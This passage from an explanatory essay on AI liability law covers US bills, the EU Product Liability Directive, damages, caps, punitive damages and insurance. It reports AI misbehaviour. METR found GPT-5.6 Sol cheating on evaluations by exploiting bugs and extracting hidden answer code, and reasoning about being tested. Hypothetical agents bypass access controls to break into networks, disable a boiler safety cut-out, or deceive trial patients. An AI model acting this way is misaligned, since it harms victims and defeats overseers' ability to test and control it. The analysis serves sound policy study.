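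OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said that this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of the company's global affairs team, testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and wanted a federal framework instead (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Uniform rules help a company that sells the same model in every state, but they do not require immunity, since several states could adopt identical reporting duties without limiting victims' claims.

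Critics focused on how little developers would have to do in return. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law does not usually require proof of intention or recklessness for highly dangerous activities. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 per cent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, his group's question did not mention the conditions for the exemption, so the figure may overstate opposition to an exemption with stricter conditions.

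The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land. In May OpenAI disavowed the immunity. Niedermeyer told the state Senate that the company had supported the bill as a step towards national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the immunity for an endorsement (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). The Illinois General Assembly's record shows no vote on SB 3444 before the bill went back to committee that month.

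Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. It requires outside audits from 2028 and gives developers no comparable protection from lawsuits. But it doesn't let victims sue over violations, and only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. N would still need an ordinary tort claim, although an audit that found D breaking its own safety rules could help show carelessness.

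A more defensible approach could combine the two Illinois bills. D would have to pass an outside audit and keep following its safety rules after release. In return, a court would presume that D had taken reasonable care, but N could still win by proving otherwise. This would give D some reward for investigating risks without defeating N's claim merely because D had published the right documents.

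### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, falls between strict liability and immunity. Its test for deployers requires recklessness, and its separate test for developers requires a failure to use reasonable safeguards. Both tests therefore require some fault, although the principle Hawley had used to promote his plan, "if you break it, you pay for it" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*), sounds like strict liability.

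The test for developers is closer to negligence than to recklessness, so N could meet it more easily. D could not escape liability by avoiding safety testing if it had other reasons to know of the danger, and after the incidents of 2026 any frontier developer would struggle to claim that it had none. The next issue would be whether D's safeguards were reasonable, and the Hand test would apply again. D would probably be liable if it had left out the $2 million precaution, but if it had paid for the precaution and the agent broke in anyway, N would still bear the whole loss.

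For businesses like B, the test is less clear. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent itself must act recklessly, so a court would have to decide how software can be reckless. Hawley earlier referred to users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". The drafters should adopt that version, because a court can ask what B's managers knew when they gave the agent access to B's systems.

The bill is also narrower than general negligence law, since it covers hacking but not, for example, an agent that gives dangerous medical advice. But it would impose criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy said that the heads of AI companies could face prison. Criminal law usually requires a more culpable state of mind than having reason to know about a risk. If an executive made an honest mistake about which safeguards were reasonable, it might be fair for the company to pay damages, but prison is much harder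 to justify. The drafters could keep the current test for damages and require actual knowledge or recklessness for a crime.

The bill had not passed by early November. In that month's elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation that would cover company liability. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so a liability bill would need either his signature or a substantial number of Republican votes.

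## Writing terms that a court can verify

Whichever standard applies, N has to prove facts about a system it does not control. N may need to show that D's agent caused the break-in, that D had reason to know of the danger, and that a better safeguard was available. Even a generous term will not compensate N if it depends on a fact that nobody can prove in court.

### Observable and verifiable facts

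Economists distinguish what the parties to a contract can observe from what a court can verify. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and no contract can cover them all in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce and more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may well allow it. In the theory Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open, so the mine's owner chooses which coal to supply.

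D has a similar advantage over B. Their contract can set the agent's price, but D decides how to train the agent, what to test for and when to stop looking for problems. Hart's work on private prisons suggests that D might economise on what the contract doesn't adequately cover. Prison contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail but do not adequately cover the quality of the guards, so a contractor can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified ones.

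A contract can also fail because it depends on a fact that nobody can prove. Suppose a contract pays the mine more when its costs are high, and both sides know that its real cost is $40 a ton. The mine can claim $50, and a judge who has only two conflicting statements cannot tell who is right. The cost is observable, because both sides know it, but it is not verifiable.

Suppose that D and B's contract removes D's $2 million liability cap if D knew before release that the agent tended to get around access controls. An engineer at D mentions this tendency to a manager at B over lunch, and nobody writes it down. After the break-in, both companies know that the cap should no longer apply, but if D denies the conversation, B probably can't prove it and the cap stays. D can foresee this, so the clause gives it hardly any reason to be careful. If B had a 10 per cent chance of proving what D knew,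 a promise to pay $300 million would deter D about as much as the certainty of paying $30 million.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that a sufficiently clever contract could get around this problem. In the coal example, it would work like this:

1. The mine states its cost, say $50 a ton.
2. The plant can accept this figure or challenge it by claiming that the true cost is $40.
3. If the plant challenges, the mine pays a large fine to a third party and then gets an offer to sell at $45.
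4. If the mine sells, it reveals that it lied, since it would lose money at $45 if its cost were really $50. The plant then receives the fine. If the mine refuses to sell, the plant has to pay a fine of its own.

The mine therefore does best to state its true cost at the start. But Hart knows of no real contract that uses such a mechanism, and he thinks this is because people are not fully rational. The mechanism also wouldn't help N, because it works only if both sides already know the truth and have agreed to take part. N knows little about D's model and has no contract with D.

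Real contracts often use facts that outsiders can check. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, which found that venture capital deals often give the investor more control if the start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. An accountant can check either figure. Few of the facts that matter in AI terms can be checked as reliably.

### How provable the facts of an AI accident are

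| Fact | Who is likely to know it first | Evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | N | Bank records, repair invoices | Easy for stolen money and repairs, harder for lost revenue |
| Which model did it | D, or nobody | The agent's activity logs, network records | Hard without D's logs |
| What D knew | D | Test results, incident reports, emails | Possible if D wrote it down |
| Whether a safeguard was reasonable | Nobody for certain | Expert testimony, costs, industry practice | A court can decide, but its decision is hard to predict |
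| How capable the model was | D, in part | Test scores | Depends on the test and how it is scored |

Identifying the model can be difficult, as OpenAI's week-long delay in connecting its own agents to the Hugging Face attack suggests. A court can always decide whether conduct was reasonable, because that is a judgement and not a hidden fact, but D and N may spend years and a lot of money on experts before they learn the decision.

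Each additional fact that N must prove lowers its chance of winning. Suppose N has a 95 per cent chance of proving its loss, a 60 per cent chance of proving which model caused it and a 40 per cent chance of proving what D knew. If these chances are independent, N has about a 23 per cent chance of proving all three, so its $300 million claim is worth about $68 million on average. Under strict liability, N would not have to prove what D knew, which would raise its chance of winning to 57 per cent and the average value of its claim to $171 million.

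### A clause that depends on a time horizon

Capability seems well suited to a precise clause, because testers can express it as a number. For example, a statute could make D strictly liable for break-ins once its model's 50% time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) passes 24 hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

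| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Past 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

D would rely on the first row and N on the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so a court would have no good basis for choosing among them.

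The drafter could specify METR's standard method, which would at least produce a single answer. Its estimate is 11.3 hours, so D would not be strictly liable. But the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the true value could easily be above the threshold. The standard method also gives a lower score to a model that cheats more. D could therefore stay below the threshold by selling a model that breaks rules, and rule-breaking is one of the things N has most reason to fear.

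A numerical clause works better when the model is far from the threshold. METR earlier estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The whole range is well below 24 hours, so the clause clearly would not have applied. But the clause becomes unreliable when models are capable enough for it to matter.

Another option is to rely on the assessor's judgement instead of one score. METR could not give a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A clause could require a named assessor to decide whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help, and require the court to accept the answer unless it is plainly unreasonable. The clause also needs a default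 for cases where the assessor cannot tell. If the stricter rule applied in those cases, D would have a reason to help produce better tests.

### Logs, assessors and outcome triggers

The most direct way to make facts provable is to require D to record them. For an AI agent, useful logs would show which version of the model was running, what instructions it received, which tools and passwords it used, and which outside computers it contacted. B could ask for audit rights to these records in its contract, but N would need a statute to get them.

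A duty to keep logs needs a penalty for losing them. Suppose D's agent did break into N, and N could prove this 90 per cent of the time with D's logs and 10 per cent of the time without them. On a $300 million claim, D would save $240 million on average by having no logs, so a small fine would not persuade it to keep them. A presumption would do more. It tells the court to treat a fact as true unless the other side disproves it, for example:

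> If a developer cannot produce the activity logs that this Act requires, the court shall presume that its agent caused the loss, unless the developer proves otherwise.

N should first have to produce some evidence that points to D's agent. Otherwise, anyone with a loss could sue any developer that had misplaced its logs. Logs can also contain trade secrets and private information about D's customers, so courts need a way to examine them confidentially.

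Named assessors can help a court interpret difficult evidence, but only if they are free to report what they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A statute that gives an assessor's findings legal effect should therefore let the assessor report to a court or regulator without D's approval. It should also name a replacement in case the assessor closes or refuses the work.

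A drafter can avoid some of these problems by tying the terms to the outcome of an accident instead of to the model or the developer's conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its ARCH Act, argues for this because "victims can't prove what they can't see", since design and safety choices are hidden inside the developers' labs. Deaths, days of interrupted service and stolen money leave evidence that the victims themselves hold. A term that applied whenever an AI agent stopped a payments network for more than 24 hours would be much easier to use than one about a 24-hour time horizon. But N would still have to prove that D's agent was responsible, and an outcome trigger cannot make D take any particular precaution before an accident, so a drafter who wants to require one still needs some measure of what the model can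 do.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers AI, combines disclosure orders with presumptions and replaces a product liability directive from 1985. A correction published in May 2026 made it apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones.

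The directive defines software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes software that runs in the cloud, and the law treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Bare source code is not a product, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether the product can keep learning after release, how it is likely to interact with other products, and safety-related cybersecurity requirements.

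N could not use any of this because it is a company, and only natural persons have a right to compensation. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. Even a worker whose wages were stolen in the break-in might struggle to claim compensation, since stolen money is arguably neither damaged nor destroyed.

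C, an individual in Germany, has a better claim. She uses an agent from D to run the devices in her home. The agent switches off her boiler's safety cut-out, and the boiler burns her. Her losses are €200,000.

C's first difficulty is that D has most of the evidence. Once she has sued and shown enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order D to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Her medical records and a message in the boiler's memory might be enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make D present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which is useful when the raw logs run to millions of lines. D can ask for evidence from C on similar terms.

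If the evidence is still incomplete, C may be able to use one of these presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if D fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- It presumes a defect if C shows that the agent breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- It presumes a defect if C shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Switching off a boiler's safety cut-out could well qualify.
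- It presumes causation once C has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, as burns are with an overheating boiler.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if C faces excessive difficulties in proving them, for instance because of technical complexity, and shows that what she has to prove is likely.

D can rebut each of these. It might use its logs to show that the command came from another program, or that C had told the agent to override the boiler.

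A contract cannot limit or exclude D's liability to C. D must pay in full even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage, but the court may reduce the award if C was partly at fault.

### Defences and time limits

The most important defence for AI developers is probably the state-of-the-art defence. A developer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so the developer can't rely on its own ignorance. The relevant knowledge is what existed when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The more natural reading is that a developer that keeps running and updating a model has to keep up with the science, although it might argue that the word "or" lets it consider only what was knowable at release.

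D might also argue that nobody fully understands why large AI models behave as they do, but a defect can be discoverable even if nobody can explain it. If the agent switches off a safety device once in every 10,000 runs, D would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once in 30,000 test runs. D's argument is more plausible if a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and METR worried that later models might learn to evade detection. If a model's behaviour during testing concealed a defect, a court might have to decide whether D could have discovered it.

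D can also ordinarily avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. D runs the agent on its own servers, so it could rarely use this defence.

C has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be liable. This protects people who take time to learn whose AI system harmed them. She must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or within 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If D launched the agent on 1 March 2027 and C identified D in June 2031, she would have until June 2034. Someone injured by the same version in 2036 would have only until 1 March 2037. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.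 D would therefore need to keep its logs for about ten years for them to be available for every ordinary claim.

### National versions of the directive

An EU directive generally does not create duties between private parties until a country writes it into national law, and the deadline for this one was 9 December 2026. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries were under way, and 13, including France and Spain, had made no significant progress. This count left out Germany, which published its new act on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still had not published a draft on 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline. On the same date, Austria had no government bill before parliament (Januschewsky,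 *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In countries that miss the deadline, people like C may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

The national laws are meant to be nearly identical, but they are already diverging. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption about difficulties of proof, which makes it easier to use. According to Jones Day, Sweden thinks the presumptions reverse the burden of proof in practice. Countries may also limit the state-of-the-art defence under certain conditions. Finland's draft leaves it out, while Germany and Sweden proposed to keep it, partly to make insurance prices predictable. If nobody could have discovered the defect, C could therefore lose in Germany and win in Finland on the same facts.

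Germany's act goes further on disclosure than the directive does. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts can order evidence from third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators, as well as from the defendant. An independent expert can examine source code or training data while the other side has access only through its lawyers. The procedure comes from German patent disputes and also stops manufacturers who are sued together from learning each other's secrets. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, did not adopt a proposed ban on fishing expeditions, broad requests made in the hope of finding something useful.

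C should still sue D directly rather than just ask for its records. If she sued only the boiler's manufacturer, D, as a third party, could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption of defect. She also can't use disclosure to decide whether to sue. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, the German draft required a pending lawsuit and created no general right to see evidence beforehand.

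### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in September 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. This would probably have helped N more than the product directive does, because a company can sue for negligence but cannot make a product liability claim under the new rules.

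The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, and it formally did so that October. The official reason was that the Commission foresaw no agreement (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Some lawmakers and member states had tried to save the proposal (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025), but the European Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

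American pressure may have contributed to the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. U.S. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris before the announcement, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects had already looked poor. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her concern is reasonable, since national rules differ even under the product directive, which demands more uniformity. But the withdrawal left fault claims under 27 national systems, so it did not make the rules more uniform. The Commission said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach.

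### Wrongful payouts and defensive secrecy

Presumptions help people with good claims, but they also make developers pay for some harm that their products did not cause. Suppose 100 people make plausible claims of €1 million each against D, and D's agent was at fault in 60 of the cases. If claimants had to prove everything, 20 of the 60 might win, along with 2 of the other 40 by mistake. With presumptions, D might disprove 30 of the 40 mistaken claims and wrongly defeat 3 of the good ones. The 60 real victims would then receive €57 million instead of €20 million, while wrongful payouts would rise from €2 million to €10 million.

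This is probably a good exchange, but it could become a bad one if easier proof attracted many more weak claims. With 200 more mistaken claims and the same error rate, D would wrongly pay €60 million, which is more than the real victims receive. Jones Day, which advises companies on such cases, expects more litigation because of the presumptions, outside funding for lawsuits and the end of the old €500 threshold for property damage. No one has yet measured how often courts award compensation to the wrong people under the new rules, but the directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the Commission must evaluate how it is working by 9 December 2030.

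The conditions on each presumption therefore matter. C must make a plausible case before she gets D's records. If technical difficulty makes a defect or causal link hard to prove, the court presumes it only once she shows that it is likely. American claimants already win if their case is more probable than not, whereas many European courts demand greater certainty, so an American legislature would gain little by copying the presumption for technical difficulty. It would change more by adopting one for missing logs.

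The other drawback is defensive secrecy. Disclosure orders add to the problem Ramakrishnan raised, because a court may read any test results a developer writes down. The directive only partly deals with this. D loses the argument over defects if it withholds evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but if it never kept a log, it may have nothing to withhold, and C would have to rely on another presumption.

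Presumptions can also give D a reason to keep records. When C has the burden of proof, D often benefits if nobody can tell what happened. Once a presumption applies, D loses unless it can show what happened, so it will want logs that could clear it. D has less reason to keep an internal study that finds a dangerous tendency, because it would rarely need the study to win a case and could easily lose one because of it. A drafter could therefore reserve the harshest presumption for missing activity logs, which D's systems can record automatically. The drafter could also let the court's expert examine safety studies in confidence, so that D has somewhat less to fear from looking for problems.

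## Setting the amount and securing the money to pay it

Even if N proves that D is liable, N might not collect $300 million, because the law might not allow compensation for all of its losses, a cap might limit the award, or D might not have the money.

### Which losses count

Lawyers use the term "heads of damage" for the kinds of loss that a claimant can recover. Courts compensate physical injury most reliably, and an injured person can ordinarily claim medical bills, lost earnings and an amount for pain. An owner of damaged property can usually claim repair costs and any income lost as a result of the damage. Courts are much less willing to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss or for distress without physical injury.

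N's $300 million could, for example, include $90 million that thieves took, $30 million that N spent investigating the break-in and restoring corrupted data, and $180 million in revenue that it lost while its network was down.

| How the law treats the losses | Stolen money ($90 million) | Investigation and repair ($30 million) | Lost revenue ($180 million) | N recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them are purely financial | No | No | No | Nothing |
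| The money and the data are property, but the revenue is a separate financial loss | Yes | Yes | No | $120 million |
| The lost revenue results from damage to N's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | $300 million |
| A statute covers financial loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | $300 million |

The same proof of carelessness could therefore be worth nothing, $120 million or $300 million. Lost revenue matters in most break-ins, not just N's. Reuters reports in *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* that business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber insurance claim.

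Courts have good reason to be cautious about financial loss, because it spreads. If 20,000 employers rely on N and each loses $10,000 because it cannot pay its staff on time, their losses add $200 million to the total. Their employees may then miss rent payments, and nearby shops may lose sales. D could not estimate or insure against liability with no clear limit. This is a reason to limit who can claim, but N's own claim does not raise the problem. A statute could cover the financial losses of anyone whose systems an agent breaks into, and exclude people who merely depend on those systems.

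Distress is harder to value. If an agent published the medical records of 50,000 patients, most patients might suffer embarrassment and worry but have no bills or lost wages. Having a court value each person's distress would be slow and expensive. A statute could instead set a fixed sum per patient. At $2,000 each, D would owe $100 million. This would overpay some patients and underpay others, but without a fixed sum most would probably get nothing.

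### Arguments for and against a cap

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends a statutory cap on developers' liability for catastrophic AI accidents, mainly on these grounds:

- Insurers could not offer affordable cover for an unlimited and very uncertain liability.
- A company's assets already limit what it can pay. If the cap is well above that amount and the company must insure up to the cap, victims have access to more money than they would without the law.
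- Beyond some point, more liability would not produce more care. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers safer, and thinks that it would only make them do less.
- Frontier AI may benefit people who do not pay for it, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable.

The main argument against caps is that a low cap leaves victims undercompensated and weakens the incentive to be careful. Under strict liability with no cap, the $2 million precaution that halves the yearly risk of N's loss would save D $3 million a year in expected damages. With a cap of $150 million, it would save only $1.5 million, which is less than it costs, so D would be better off without it. The cap has to be above $200 million for the precaution to pay for itself.

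Trout's argument does not support a $200 million cap, because D can pay far more than that. It supports a cap of, say, $20 billion for a company that could pay $10 billion, and only if the law also requires insurance. If a legislature adopted that cap without the insurance requirement, victims would lose most of the benefit.

The drafter must also decide how victims share a capped sum. If D's agent broke into four networks whose owners lost $300 million each, and the cap were $600 million per accident, each owner would receive half its loss. A statute could give priority to people with physical injuries, since a company can usually absorb a loss more easily than a person can. Another option is to cap only damages for pain and distress, but that is hardest on children and retired people, who have little or no lost income to claim.

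### When even the developer is judgment-proof

B can't pay most of N's loss, which makes it "judgment-proof" for that part, and a big enough accident would make D judgment-proof too. Suppose D's models have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss, perhaps by shutting down a region's power grid for weeks. The expected cost is $50 million a year. But D can pay only $10 billion, so it bears only $10 million of that expected cost, and other people bear the remaining $40 million.

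This affects which precautions D will take. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $25 million of expected loss but save D only $5 million, so D would have no financial reason to buy it, even under strict liability.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies behave this way, including a study of drilling by Judson Boomhower. He then asks which AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI's position would depend on whether investors gave it more money or pulled out.

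Trout's paper put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion, and investors have since valued the company far more highly. But a high valuation doesn't mean a company has the cash to pay damages, and its shares may be worth much less after it has caused a disaster. Some possible losses would also exceed any company's means. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and someone might use AI to release a worse virus (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

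The same post proposes shared residual liability, which would make frontier developers jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay. American states have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which guaranty associations cover the customers of an insurer that fails. Five developers with $10 billion each could together pay the whole $50 billion loss, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But a careful developer could lose everything because of a rival's mistake, so it would need some power to inspect the rival's work. The proposal would also cover little of a $16 trillion loss.

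### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil, who favours strict liability for frontier AI, proposes collecting the missing $40 million before a catastrophe happens. D cannot pay for most of the harm from a catastrophe afterwards, but it can pay punitive damages for having risked one when a smaller accident reveals the danger. D would pay these on top of compensation for the smaller accident.

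His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe and was lucky to find out otherwise before it did greater harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes the alternative, a system that behaves well until it can escape human control.

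N's break-in could be a warning of this kind. Suppose such a case has a 5 per cent chance of arising each year. To collect an average of $40 million a year, a court would have to add $800 million in each case, so D would owe N $1.1 billion. D's expected cost from the catastrophic risk would then be the full $50 million a year. If courts recognised that the $20 million safeguard lowered the risk, and halved the punitive damages too, the safeguard would halve this cost. D would save $25 million and so have a reason to buy it.

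Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award, S. With U in place of his N, to avoid confusion with the payments network, it is:

S = U × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- U is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, here $40 million.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss, here $300 million.
- CT is the total expected harm for which people could collect damages. A 5 per cent chance of a $300 million loss makes this $15 million.
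- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries that people could sue for.

If EP equals EA, the award is $40 million × 20, or $800 million. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. If N's case had an EP of 0.2 and the average, EA, were 1, the award would fall to $160 million. The formula includes this adjustment because D might otherwise prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely.

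The formula's definition of CT needs fixing before it goes into a statute. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he also writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On that second reading, CT would be $300 million in N's case and the award would be only $40 million. Such cases have a 5 per cent chance of arising, so D would expect to pay $2 million a year in punitive damages instead of $40 million. A drafter who wants D to bear the whole risk should define CT as the harm that D could have expected beforehand.

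### Objections to the punitive damages proposal

Juries would have to estimate the catastrophic risk, and Weil would have them rely on expert testimony and tests of the model. For each way a catastrophe could happen, testers would estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing it and the chance that it would do so if it could. Ignoring the accident that followed, the jury would then decide what risk a reasonable person with D's information would have estimated when D trained or released the model.

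Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects these estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. The award would vary with them. If a jury put the yearly chance of the $50 billion loss at 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the award would be $80 million, and if it chose 1 per cent, the award would be $8 billion. D might then decide that it was safer to invest in lawyers than in safeguards. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure, but he thinks juries can choose one within a reasonable range. That answer would be better if experts' ranges were narrow, but METR could not give a robust figure even for the length of task that one model could complete.

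The U.S. Constitution's limits on punitive awards are another difficulty. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would satisfy due process if their ratio to the compensation exceeded single digits. N's $800 million award passes this test because it is less than three times the $300 million in compensation. But the ratio rises with the catastrophic risk. Weil gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If 8 billion lives are worth $10 million each, the expected harm is $80 billion, which is more than 5,000 times D's $15 million of expected compensable harm.

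*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) may be a greater obstacle. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case. The punitive award Weil proposes would be based on harm to people outside the case, and that harm would not have happened. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for this, and that punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, which the plaintiff may be unable to prove. He replies that punitive damages also exist to deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too little, and that legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

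A statute could remove the recklessness requirement and give developers fair notice of what they might owe. But the award would still have to be constitutional, and that would depend on whether judges saw it as a charge for creating a risk or as a punishment. Calling it "punitive damages" makes it harder to argue that it is a charge.

The proposal would also be a poor deterrent if a dangerous model were likely to cause a catastrophe without causing smaller accidents first, because there would be no cases in which to collect the $40 million. Weil agrees, which is one reason he also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. The punitive damages may be hard to insure, however. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) describes a new standard clause that excludes them from general liability policies. D could pay $800 million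 out of its $10 billion, but a start-up might be unable to pay either the punitive damages or compensation for a catastrophe.

Trout instead proposes a compulsory government programme that charges developers a risk-based fee for each training run. In the example, the fees would total $40 million a year. D would know the cost in advance, and the limits on punitive awards would not apply. The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. It would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

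### Compulsory insurance, deposits and bonds

A law can also require D to show before any accident that it has access to enough money. There are three main ways to do this:

- Compulsory insurance makes D buy a policy of a stated size from an outside insurer.
- Self-insurance lets D rely on its own money, either in a reserve or through a captive, an insurance company that D owns and that insures only D.
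- A bond is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay victims if D does not. The bank or insurer can then recover the money from D.

Suppose D had to buy $10 billion of insurance on top of its own $10 billion. At a 0.1 per cent yearly risk, the policy would cost $10 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer could see that D had halved the risk, it could halve the premium, and D would save $10 million a year in total instead of $5 million. D would then buy a safeguard that cost $8 million, but still not the one that costs $20 million, because nobody has insured the remaining $30 billion.

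A reserve is a more expensive way to secure the same sum. If D could earn five percentage points more by investing $10 billion in its business, setting the money aside would cost it $500 million a year. A bond is cheaper but depends on D having assets the bank can recover, so it mainly protects victims against a company that might spend or hide its money. Economists disagree about whether compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets better encourages care. Trout's 2025 paper reports that a minimum level of assets may be better where a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance where it mainly controls how bad the accident is.

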